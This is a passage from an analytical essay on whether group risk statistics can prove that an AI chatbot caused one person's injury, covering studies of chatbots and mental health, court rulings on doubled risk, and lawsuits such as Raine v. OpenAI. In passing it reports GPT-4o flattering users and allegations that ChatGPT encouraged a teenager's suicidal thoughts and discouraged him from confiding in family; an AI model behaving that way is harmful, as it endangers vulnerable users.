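Another figure in the same announcement may be more useful. OpenAI estimates that its new safeguards and improved model cut the rate of answers that fell short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. When a company replaces a bad answer with a better one, researchers can compare people who asked before the change with people who asked after it, as they could if the assistant's maker withdrew the stopping schedule. But OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who received the answers. Its classification of the answers is also uncertain, because the clinicians who judged them agreed with each other only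 71–77% of the time.

### Hospital records

Hospitals record injuries but seldom record whether the patient used a chatbot. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, and found a match for 126 patients. The notes of 38 were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often involving delusions, and the notes of 32 described uses that seemed constructive. Nobody had routinely asked the patients about chatbots, so the other 53,848 include an unknown number of users.

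The researchers wrote that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. The OECD's monitor nevertheless logged the study as an incident. Its AI-generated summary, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), presents worsening symptoms as a finding of the study. The monitor justifies the incident label on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to" such harm.

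In *New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the Danish study, psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as medical advice, since a doctor can recommend caution on much weaker evidence than a claimant needs in court.

A larger American search found fewer cases. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, researchers classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", or psychosis linked with chatbot use. In 64% of those cases, they judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have started new ones. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial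 intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how three raters read the notes and lists another 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with chatbots were neutral.

Dividing 28 by 215,712 does not give the risk from chatbots, because most of those patients may never have used one. We also can't conclude that chatbots harmed 28 of the 45 patients with psychosis who used them, because clinicians are more likely to write down chatbot use when it seems relevant. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of such use among clinical patients are largely absent.

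The definition of "AI psychosis" creates a worse problem. Someone who has never used a chatbot can't have it, so the rate among the unexposed is always zero. With that rate, the risk-ratio formula gives a probability of necessity of 100%, whether or not chatbots affect anyone. A usable study would have to count all psychosis in both users and non-users.

Most of the Vanderbilt cases (24 of 28) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. GPT-4o may have contributed to the excess, but so may the growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem.

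### A survey with all four cells

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) come closest to a complete table in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. In spring 2025 they surveyed 20,847 American adults, of whom 2,152 used AI at least daily. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

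Those figures give a risk ratio of about 1.24. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the country. After adjustment, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.46. Because the outcome is common, this odds ratio overstates the adjusted risk ratio, which is about 1.2.

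| Assumption | Probability of harm | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–70% | 0–100% |
| Daily users and others were alike | 6–32% | 19–100% |

The table uses the unadjusted rates, and the adjusted risk ratio would lower the 19% to about 17%. Both figures are well below the 50% that a claimant needs. Reaching 50% would require q to be below 16%, which means daily users would have to be much less prone to depression than other people when not using AI, and it seems more likely that they would be more prone to it.

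The four cells are also a poor match for a lawsuit. The exposure is daily use of AI for any purpose, which covers thousands of outputs per person, and 39% of the comparison group had also used AI at least once. A high PHQ-9 score usually prompts a referral for treatment, but it isn't a diagnosis. Because people answered both sets of questions at the same time, the depression may have come before the AI use. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit that explanation equally well, and that they cannot exclude the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

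Following people over time helps establish the order of events. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. Everyone in the study used the service at the start, so there is no comparison group of people who never used it. The 108 who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey are a poor substitute, because they chose to stop. More than 60% of the original group did not take the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on a model of who drops out.

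*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using an AI companion. Afterwards they wrote more about other people, but also expressed more depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. However, someone might well download a companion app after a divorce, and the divorce itself would affect what they wrote for months. Reddit posts are also only indirect evidence of injury.

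*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users and record their suicidal behaviour, chatbot use and treatment. It also notes that a small proportion of users say an AI companion prevented a suicide attempt. If even a few of them are right, monotonicity is false for this exposure.

### Who asks, and who gets which answer

Distress may lead people to use chatbots. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 young American adults had used chatbots for mental health support, and that this use was associated with more anxiety and depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the conversations of 766 people. Those with at least moderate depressive symptoms used ChatGPT more for emotional support and for talking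 about loneliness, often late at night.

Timing supports this explanation in at least one group. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards.

A small amount of selection could produce the whole difference that Perlis and colleagues found. Suppose that 60% of people with a history of depression would score 10 or more on the questionnaire, against 16% of everyone else. If 36% of daily users and 22.5% of the others had such a history, then 32% of daily users and 25.9% of the others would score 10 or more, as the study recorded, even if AI had no effect on anybody.

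The assistant may also answer people in distress differently. OpenAI says it moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. Its replies contained a higher proportion of clinical material for users whose initial symptoms were more severe, although it never saw the questionnaires that measured those symptoms. But in the conversations that Sehgal and colleagues studied, ChatGPT was no more likely to direct people to a professional when they had more depressive symptoms.

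This can hide harm. In an invented example, an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at high risk of some injury. It usually recognises the high-risk users and gives 90% of them a careful answer, but it gives most of the others a careless one. With a careful answer, the risk of injury is 10% for high-risk users and 1% for the rest. A careless answer triples both risks.

| Answer received | High-risk users | Other users | Injuries | Injury rate |
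|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 900 | 90 + 9 = 99 | 5.5% |
| Careless | 100 | 8,100 | 30 + 243 = 273 | 3.3% |

The careless answer triples everyone's risk, but it looks safer in the table. The 8,200 people in the bottom row would have had 91 injuries if they had received careful answers, so carelessness caused at least 182 of their 273 injuries, or 67%. Using the top row to estimate their baseline risk would give a lower limit of zero for that share.

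Selection by distress tends to make chatbots look more harmful when researchers compare users with non-users, but it can make a bad answer look harmless when they compare one answer with another. A company that detects distress well could therefore have reassuring figures because of this selection, even if its bad answers cause harm.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes both kinds of selection, and researchers have run several randomized trials of chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine versions of a daily ChatGPT session for four weeks. Each version paired a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or impersonal). Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it, but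 it compares different assistant behaviors, which is closer to what a court needs in a negligence case.

The outcomes were scores for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics. A court is unlikely to treat that difference as an injury.

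The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to chat, beyond a requested five minutes a day, rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so this result is open to the same objection as the surveys. Fang and colleagues also adjusted their comparisons between versions for time spent. Because people assigned to a voice version chatted for longer than people assigned to text, this adjustment may undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

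*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has an unexposed group. Some participants used a companion chatbot most days for three weeks while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. It increased people's desire for social contact after one and two weeks, but that difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

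Trials of therapy chatbots are designed to measure benefits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term reductions in depressive symptoms across them, but mixed results for anxiety. In one trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more on the PHQ-9 than students who only received information. Symptom scores can fall on average while a few people get much worse, and trials this small and short would probably miss those people. Hull and colleagues report large improvements, but everyone in their study used the chatbot, and people who join a study when their symptoms are bad often improve anyway.

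One trial counted injuries that courts would recognise. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from an AI system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. On those raw counts, at least 7% of the 102 failures would not have happened without the AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, though, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, which reduces that minimum share to zero. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a statistically clear effect.

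Death or admission to hospital occurred in 14 cases with the AI and 17 without. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio of 1.94 would mean a probability of necessity of at least 48%. The trial had more than 9,000 patients but was too small to rule out an increase close to the doubling of risk that claimants look for.

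A larger trial of the same design would still measure the wrong exposure, because Agweyu and colleagues tested access to an assistant whose advice was mostly sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs accompanying its most serious alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial's average combines any harm from such outputs with the benefit of the mistakes that good outputs prevented. A patient injured after a clinician followed one of the 42 would need data comparing outcomes after that kind of advice with outcomes after sound advice. The advice also went to trained clinicians, who fully followed it in only about a fifth of the reviewed cases, whereas patients reading a chatbot's answer at home have no clinician to screen it.

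Complete data on one kind of output would include chat logs linked to hospital and death records, and counts of the same outcomes among comparable people who received a different answer. Existing sources provide much less. The last column of the table below gives the bounds for a person who was exposed and injured.

| Source | What it supplies | What is missing | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
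| Incident databases | Some injuries among the exposed | Number of users; all unexposed people; unreported injuries | 0–100% |
| Company prevalence figures | Share of users who show signs of crisis | Injuries; the same signs in non-users | 0–100% |
| Hospital notes that mention chatbots | Some exposed patients with symptoms | Chatbot use by other patients; the same outcome in non-users | 0–100% |
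| Survey of daily AI use and depression | All four cells, for a symptom score | Order of events; earlier illness; which outputs people received | 0–100%, or 19–100% if the groups were alike |
| Studies of companion users over time | Changes in well-being or language | A legal injury; random assignment | 0–100% |
| Trials of chatbots for the public | Average scores under assigned conditions | A legal injury; the effect of a faulty output | 0–100% |
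| Kenyan trial of AI advice to clinicians | Injury rates with and without the AI | The effect of a faulty output; patients who consult an AI themselves | 0–100% after adjustment |

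## How have courts used group risks as proof about one claimant?

Long before chatbots, courts had to decide what group figures could prove about one claimant, mostly in suits over vaccines, medicines and asbestos. Many adopted the shortcut that if an exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury, it probably caused an exposed claimant's injury, because 1 − 1/(risk ratio) is then above 50%. The stroke claimant, with a ratio of 3, would pass this test, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

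### From sufficient to necessary

The best-known early statement of the rule is in *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about the swine-flu vaccine. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that also affects unvaccinated people, and no medical test could show whether the vaccine had caused a particular case. But the government had unusually good data because it had counted cases across the country. A federal court in California reasoned that if vaccinated people faced more than twice the normal risk, the vaccine had more likely than not caused any given case among them. The court grouped cases by how long after the injection they began, because the extra risk faded over the following weeks.

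Around the same time, according to *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation*, many commentators wanted larger changes to the law, such as making the defendant disprove causation. Courts declined to make those changes, but they let both sides rely more and more on statistics.

Claimants in *Cook* could win by showing a ratio above 2, but in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* the lack of such a ratio could defeat a claim. Two children with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that their mothers had taken. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit held that they needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and none of their epidemiologists said that it had. The court admitted that the rule would be unfair to some people. If a drug raises a risk by half, at least a third of the injured users would not have been injured without it, and none of them can recover on the statistics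 alone. But the court said the opposite rule would also be unfair, because it would compensate everyone who might have been affected, including people the drug had not injured. It also said that a claimant could combine a ratio below 2 with other evidence.

Some later courts paid less attention to that last point. In a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants, which the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman quotes on his blog, Tortini, a California federal court said that population studies can show the cause of one person's disease only if they find a ratio above 2. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists other such decisions, including *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare*, a 2001 New York federal case in which the judge excluded an expert and said that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if the ratio is above 2. In another Bendectin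 case, the Texas Supreme Court defended the requirement as a compromise between what the law needs and what science can deliver.

American courts have never agreed on how much an exposure must raise a group's risk to prove that it injured one claimant. The third *Restatement* reports that many courts accept a doubling of risk as proof and some require at least that much, while others accept less if the claimant can rule out other known causes. Suppose that 150 in every 10,000 exposed people are injured, compared with 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people, and that an infection causes 60 of those 100 injuries. If the exposure adds the same number of injuries whether or not people have the infection, a claimant who never had it can exclude those 60, which leaves 40 injuries that would have happened anyway and 50 that the exposure added. The probability that the exposure caused the claimant's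 injury is then 50 in 90, or 56%, even though the overall risk is only 1.5 times as high with the exposure. The *Restatement* concludes that a fixed threshold is usually inappropriate.

### The rule in England

An English court adopted the rule in *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a trial of seven lead cases about blood clots in women who took "third generation" contraceptive pills. The claims failed because Mr Justice Mackay did not find that the pills had doubled the risk.

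Before the judge looked at any numbers, both sides in that case had agreed to compare the newer pills with second-generation pills rather than with no pill. The choice mattered a great deal because second-generation pills also cause clots, so a comparison with no pill would have produced a higher ratio. The stopping schedule likewise had four different answers, depending on what it was compared with.

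English courts also applied the rule to a worker with bladder cancer who had smoked and been exposed to carcinogens at work. Critics objected that the rule suits causes that act separately, so that each cancer results from one or the other. Cigarette smoke and the workplace both exposed him to amines, and if nobody knows how amines cause the cancer, the two sources may have caused it together. A similar difficulty would arise if a patient had read the same advice in an assistant's schedule and a forum post.

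In *Vadera v Shaw*, another English case, a woman blamed her stroke on the contraceptive Logynon. The Court of Appeal held that her claim failed because there was no statistically significant link between the pill and strokes. Lord Justice Henry thought this was common sense, since a connection that might be coincidence can't be a probable cause. But a significance test measures how easily chance could produce a difference that large if the pill did nothing, and a small study can fail the test even when the pill is dangerous. The difference in the invented records, which include 300 strokes, would pass easily. Most available trials of AI systems record too few injuries to pass.

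The UK Supreme Court considered the doubled-risk rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. She had breathed small amounts of asbestos at the defendant's factory and in her town's air, and the factory exposure had raised her risk by 18%. A ratio of 1.18 gives a lower limit of only 15%, far short of proof on the balance of probabilities. The claim still succeeded because English law has a special rule that a material increase in risk is enough in mesothelioma cases. The justices unanimously held that the doubling test did not apply in such cases. They disagreed about whether it should apply to other injuries, but their remarks didn't settle the question because the case didn't depend on it.

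### What American judges now read

The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition of their *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* on 31 December 2025. The law firm Dechert expects courts to consult the manual, though it isn't law, when they decide whether to admit expert testimony. Those decisions can end a case before a jury hears it.

The law professors Steve Gold and Michael Green wrote the epidemiology chapter of the fourth *Reference Manual* with two epidemiologists, Jonathan Chevrier and Brenda Eskenazi. In Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, Schachtman found that much of it carried over from the third edition. In that edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) told judges that epidemiology addresses general causation, not what caused a particular person's disease. They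 also warned that a doubled risk is an unreliable guide when an exposure makes a disease start earlier. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) criticizes the *Restatement* reporters for giving a similar warning and citing the manual's second edition for it. Green was one of those reporters and also co-wrote the manual's chapter, so the two books are not independent authorities for this caution.

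The new edition keeps an exception for "signature diseases", which do not occur without a particular exposure. Its examples are asbestosis and vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took DES. Schachtman argues in Tortini's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) that the DES example is wrong, because doctors knew of the cancer before anyone took DES in pregnancy, and young women who were never exposed occasionally get it. The very high risk ratio for DES is still strong evidence, but it leaves room for a different cause. Only asbestos can cause asbestosis, by definition, but other lung scarring can look the same, so the dispute becomes whether the patient has asbestosis. This problem would be worse for "AI psychosis", because there is no tissue for a pathologist to examine.

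In the toxicology chapter, Eaton and colleagues ask experts to consider how likely the disease would have been without the exposure, which is a question about Y0. They also describe a case that doesn't fit well with the idea of competing causes. Hepatitis B multiplies the risk of liver cancer by about ten, and aflatoxin, a poison from mould on food, multiplies it by about three. People with both have about sixty times the normal risk. If those figures are causal, a patient with both who gets liver cancer had at least an 83% chance of avoiding it without aflatoxin (1 − 10/60), and at least a 95% chance without hepatitis B (1 − 3/60). The percentages add up to more than 100% because at least 78% of these cancers needed both causes. Showing that the virus was a cause therefore gives no reason to rule out aflatoxin. Lawyers who defend AI companies often point to a claimant's earlier illness,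 but where the illness and the AI output work together in this way, both can be causes.

Eaton and colleagues also report that courts give little weight to the mere fact that an injury followed an exposure, but give it more if science has already linked the two. This helps the stroke claimant more than it would help someone who became depressed during a year of heavy chatbot use.

Experts sometimes describe their judgment as a calculation to justify applying group data to one person. The epidemiology chapter reports that Bayesian analysis, which updates a starting probability as evidence comes in, has gained a "toehold" in litigation. One of its three examples is *Langrell*, in which a court let a cancer specialist testify that railroad work had caused a man's tonsil cancer. Schachtman examined that example in a post that appears with Tortini's *Bias Everywhere* (2026). The expert had said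 he used a Bayesian approach, but the court's account contains no starting probability or updating. In two similar railroad cases, judges excluded the same expert. A judge can easily test whether an expert used Bayesian analysis by asking for the numbers. In the stroke case, an honest Bayesian would have to state a belief about q, and that belief would largely determine the answer.

### Injuries that would have come later

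Greenland and Robins developed the most serious objection to requiring a risk ratio of 2 in a series of papers on compensation. The formula 1 − 1/(risk ratio) gives what they call the excess fraction, the share of injuries beyond the number expected without the exposure. The etiologic fraction, the share of injuries to which the exposure contributed, can be larger because the exposure may have hastened some injuries that would have happened anyway.

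An example with three stroke patients shows this. The table lists the day each patient would have a stroke without the schedule, and two versions of what happens with the schedule.

| Patient | Without the schedule | With it, version 1 | With it, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 30 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| B | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| C | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 10 |

Three strokes occur within 90 days with or without the schedule, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero. Yet the schedule brought forward all three strokes in version 1 and one in version 2. Researchers could not tell the two versions apart even with a perfect unexposed comparison group, because the exposed patients have strokes on days 10, 30 and 60 in both.

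Greenland and Robins wrote in 2000 that they knew of no cancer or other important chronic disease for which biologists could exclude mechanisms of this sort. The philosopher Alex Broadbent relies on their argument in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* (2011). He concludes that a ratio above 2 can be enough to prove causation, but that courts must never require one, because the ratio sets only a minimum for the probability of causation. If that minimum is above 50% and there is no other evidence, the claimant should win. If it is below 50%, the ratio doesn't settle the question. Broadbent also rejects the common view that statistics are worthless in court without evidence specific to the claimant.

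In Tortini's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, Schachtman makes several replies:

- Claimants have the burden of proof. If the ratio is below 2 and there is no other evidence, they have not met it, whatever the true probability might be.
- If an injury would have happened anyway, the exposure is not its but-for cause.
- Earlier onset can be measured. Epidemiologists can calculate separate ratios for different periods after exposure, and a claimant could use the ratio for the right period.
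- An exposure that causes some cases and prevents others is not typical in biology, and courts need evidence of it.

The first reply is correct, and Broadbent's position is compatible with it. A range of 33% to 100% doesn't prove that causation is more likely than not. But Schachtman also says that without other evidence the probability equals the excess fraction. That doesn't follow, because not knowing where the probability falls in the range doesn't rule out the higher values. The difference matters when a claimant has other evidence, such as a chat log. A judge who thinks the statistics prove a probability of 33% will expect the log to outweigh them, while a judge who thinks they prove at least 33% may use the log to help decide where in the range the probability falls.

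The second reply depends on how one describes the injury. Patient C in version 1 would have had a stroke by day 90 anyway, but lost 30 healthy days, which a court can compensate. The third reply only partly works. Ratios for separate periods would show that somebody had a stroke early, since nobody in the unexposed group had one on day 10, but not how many people did. On day 60, each group had exactly one stroke, a ratio of 1, even though in version 1 the schedule brought the exposed patient's stroke forward by a month.

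The fourth reply may be right for asbestos, but it is much weaker for a stopping schedule, because the schedule may protect some of the people who read it.

Neither of them defends using a ratio that confounding has distorted. Broadbent's argument starts from a ratio already known to be causal, which Schachtman rightly calls a big assumption. In June 2026, Schachtman wrote in Tortini that attributing one person's injury often requires a ratio above 2 "or even larger". A larger ratio does provide a margin for error about q, as it did for benfluorex.

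Other scientists doubt that courts should apply ratios to individuals. Richard Doll, whose work linked smoking to lung cancer, thought that for one exposed person we can speak only of how much the exposure raised the risk. In Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, Schachtman answers that doctors use the same studies to choose treatments for individuals, and suggests thinking of the claimant as a ball drawn from an urn. In the stroke case, the urn would hold 300 balls, with at least 200 red ones representing strokes that the schedule caused. The urn describes the arithmetic fairly if the groups were alike. The comparison with doctors is less convincing, because a doctor's forecast can eventually be checked against what happens to the patient, but nobody ever learns whether the schedule caused a particular claimant's stroke.

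### Lipitor, lost on both questions

In the Lipitor litigation, women who claimed the drug had caused their diabetes struggled to prove it, even though the drug was widely used and had been studied in large trials. The federal court in South Carolina that handled their claims treated each dose as a separate exposure, so evidence about 80 mg a day could not make up for the lack of proof at lower doses.

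Dividing the question this way would make it harder for people who sue over chatbots to prove their cases. By the same reasoning, a study of one model might prove nothing about its successor, and a study of daily users would be weak evidence about someone who asked a single question. Companies replace models every few months, so a claimant might never find a study of the model they used.

The women in the two test cases had other risk factors for diabetes, which is common in middle age and more so in people who are overweight. On specific causation, an expert relied heavily on the studies and the order of events to conclude that the drug had caused one woman's diabetes. The court excluded the opinion because the expert did not adequately explain why the drug, rather than her other risk factors, was responsible. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the decisions against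 the women.

The court probably reached the right result on that evidence. Under the doubling rule, if a drug raised the risk by 40%, the lower limit on the probability that it caused the disease would be 29%, and timing adds little when a disease is this common and develops this slowly. But the liver cancer figures are a reason for caution about how the court framed the question. An expert should not have to choose between the drug and a woman's weight if the two acted together. Under the but-for test, the question is whether she would have stayed healthy at the same weight without the drug.

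### A verdict against Meta and YouTube

*K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube* was the first trial among many coordinated California suits over social media. The claimant, a young woman, had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She alleged that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had made her use compulsive and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm and awarded $6 million.

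The evidence addressed general and specific causation separately, as is usual. On general causation, her side called experts such as Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who studies addiction, who testified that social media can be addictive. On specific causation, the two sides argued over her own history. Meta argued that her difficulties had other sources, including a troubled home life, and would have existed without Instagram. Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed the claimant's experts to testify and left the jury to decide what had caused her problems.

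The verdict is a finding that negligence contributed to one person's harm. It doesn't establish a probability of necessity or show whether the jurors thought she would have been well without the platforms. California's substantial-factor test does not always require jurors to think so, and, as Schachtman points out in Tortini, juries vote in secret and give no reasons. An argument that her home life had caused her problems also need not have defeated her claim, since her home life and the platforms could both have contributed.

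The verdict is not a precedent for blaming one AI output. K.G.M. complained about the design of two products over years of use, so her lawyers didn't need to show that she would have been unharmed without a particular video or post. Her exposure was more like the daily AI use that Perlis and colleagues asked about than like a stopping schedule.

### Suits over chatbots

People who sue over a chatbot often have a written record of exactly what the product told them, which K.G.M. lacked. The record makes the exposure easy to prove, but it doesn't prove what would have happened without that exposure, and the pleadings are mainly about that question.

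Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that he would be alive without it. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. The company says that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards. These are the parties' claims, and their filings don't prove them.

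The earlier history of suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites is evidence about Y0, because it raises the risk he would have faced without ChatGPT, but it does not show that he would have died in April 2025. As with the virus and the mould, his history may be part of the reason the conversations were dangerous. OpenAI also points to the messages directing him to help. These show that some outputs were careful, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the others. The alleged breach of terms bears mainly on responsibility, since a person can misuse a product and still be injured by it.

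In November 2025, seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California, four over deaths and three over other psychological harm. They concern long relationships with ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs must choose whether to treat the whole relationship or one reply as the exposure. Blaming the whole relationship lets them argue that its effects built up, but the comparison is then with a life without the chatbot, which is hard to describe. If they blame one reply, they can easily compare it with a better reply, but the several thousand other messages become part of the background.

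In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot character. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The parties later settled, and no jury decided the question.

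One suit pending in late 2026 concerns a schedule for tapering a medicine, and it is the closest real counterpart to the invented stroke case. A claim of this kind has two causal steps that need different evidence. The first is whether coming off the medicine at a given speed is likely to cause a given injury. Doctors can answer that, and for many medicines the risks of stopping too fast are well known. The second is whether the person would have come off it more slowly if the AI had given a careful answer. That is not a medical question, and the best evidence is probably the earlier messages in the chat log, as in the stroke case.

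## When does a figure for a group apply to one person?

The stroke claimant is one of the 300 patients in the top left cell of the table. The figure for that group can still be wrong for this patient because of facts that the court knows but the table omits, or facts that the claimant knows but the court does not.

### Three conditions

Dawid and colleagues set out what must hold before a court can use a study's risk ratio for one person. Let H stand for background facts that the court knows about the claimant and that the study recorded for its subjects, such as age and heart rhythm. The conditions are:

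1. Among study subjects with the same H, exposed and unexposed people had the same prospects, so there is no confounding.
2. Once the court knows H, the claimant's choice to be exposed reveals nothing more about the claimant's prospects.
3. The claimant is comparable with the study subjects who share the same H.

If all three conditions hold, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/(risk ratio), using the risk ratio for people with that background. Dawid and colleagues expect the conditions to hold only in special circumstances, and want a detailed argument in each case that they do.

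The stroke records fail the test for confounding because they don't show who had already decided to stop the medicine. A randomised trial would pass even if it recorded nothing about its participants' backgrounds.

A trial can't satisfy the condition about choice, though, because that condition concerns the claimant and what the court knows. Dawid and colleagues imagine Ann, who takes aspirin only when her headache is really bad. Ann already knows how bad it is, so she learns nothing from taking the aspirin. Someone who sees her take it learns that her headache is probably bad, and *The Probability of Causation* makes the same distinction between Ann and an onlooker. A court is in the onlooker's position, so if it knew nothing about a patient in the hidden-trait version of the stroke example, it should assign a 19% chance that the patient had already decided to stop. Learning that the patient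 asked for the schedule raises this to 57%, and learning of the stroke raises it to 76%, because 229 of the 300 strokes happened to patients who had already decided to stop.

Data on people's choices can also settle whether a drug caused one person's death. Mueller and Pearl return to their trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% without it, and suppose that outside the trial everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. Since avoiders survive without the drug, the 10% who die without it must all be people who would choose it. Everyone who would choose the drug dies with it, and only 10% of patients die with it, so these people can't be more than 10% of the population. The people who would choose the drug are therefore exactly those who die either way, and for any of them who took it and died, the probability of necessity is zero. Real patients don't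 choose this badly, but the example shows that group figures can sometimes give a certain answer about one person.

Comparability looks like the easiest condition for the stroke claimant to meet, because the claimant comes from the same records. But people who sue may differ from the 300, because patients who were wavering before they read the schedule may be more likely to blame it than patients who had made up their minds. A claimant from outside the records would have to account for further differences, such as a later version of the assistant or a different medicine.

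Corradi and Musio (2018), in *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure*, try to make these conditions testable. They would ask everyone in a randomised trial whether they wanted the treatment, then look for background facts that make this preference irrelevant to the outcome among the untreated. Without any background facts, patients in the stroke trial's control arm who wanted the schedule would have a 2.5% stroke rate, against 1% for the rest. After a split by prior decision, the rate would be 4% for decided patients and 0.5% for undecided ones, whether or not they wanted the schedule. The method would then favour that split, provided someone had recorded the decision.

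Corradi and Musio apply it to whether a hint helped a student pass a test, which is a common outcome. Strokes are rare, so if a control arm of 1,000 patients included about 100 who wanted the schedule, there would be only two or three strokes among those 100. That is too few to tell a good set of background facts from a bad one.

### Two claimants, one table

Suppose that patients who had already decided to stop would have stopped on the same day and in the same way without the schedule. Then the schedule changed nothing for them, but it raised the risk for everyone else from 0.5% to 1.67%.

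| | Had decided to stop | Had not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the schedule | 5,714 | 4,286 |
| Their strokes | 229 | 71 |
| Strokes they would have had without it | 229 | 21 |
| Probability of necessity | 0 | At least 70% |

The population bound of 17% is the right lower limit when a court can't tell which column the claimant is in, but it doesn't describe either kind of patient well. If every claimant has to rely on it, all 300 lose, including at least 50 whom the schedule injured.

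*The Probability of Causation* contains a similar invented example, with a treatment and a recovery. The lower limit is zero for one kind of patient and 75% for the other. For a patient of unknown kind it is 71%, close to the higher figure because 94% of those who took the treatment and recovered were of the kind it tends to help. Among the stroke patients, only 24% are of the kind the schedule can hurt, so not knowing the claimant's kind weakens the claim much more.

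### What a chat log can show

A court might learn which group the claimant belonged to from what the claimant typed. A patient who asked only how fast to stop taking a drug had probably already decided to stop, unlike one who asked "do I really need to keep taking these?" Testimony at trial is weaker evidence, because by then the claimant knows which answer would help the case.

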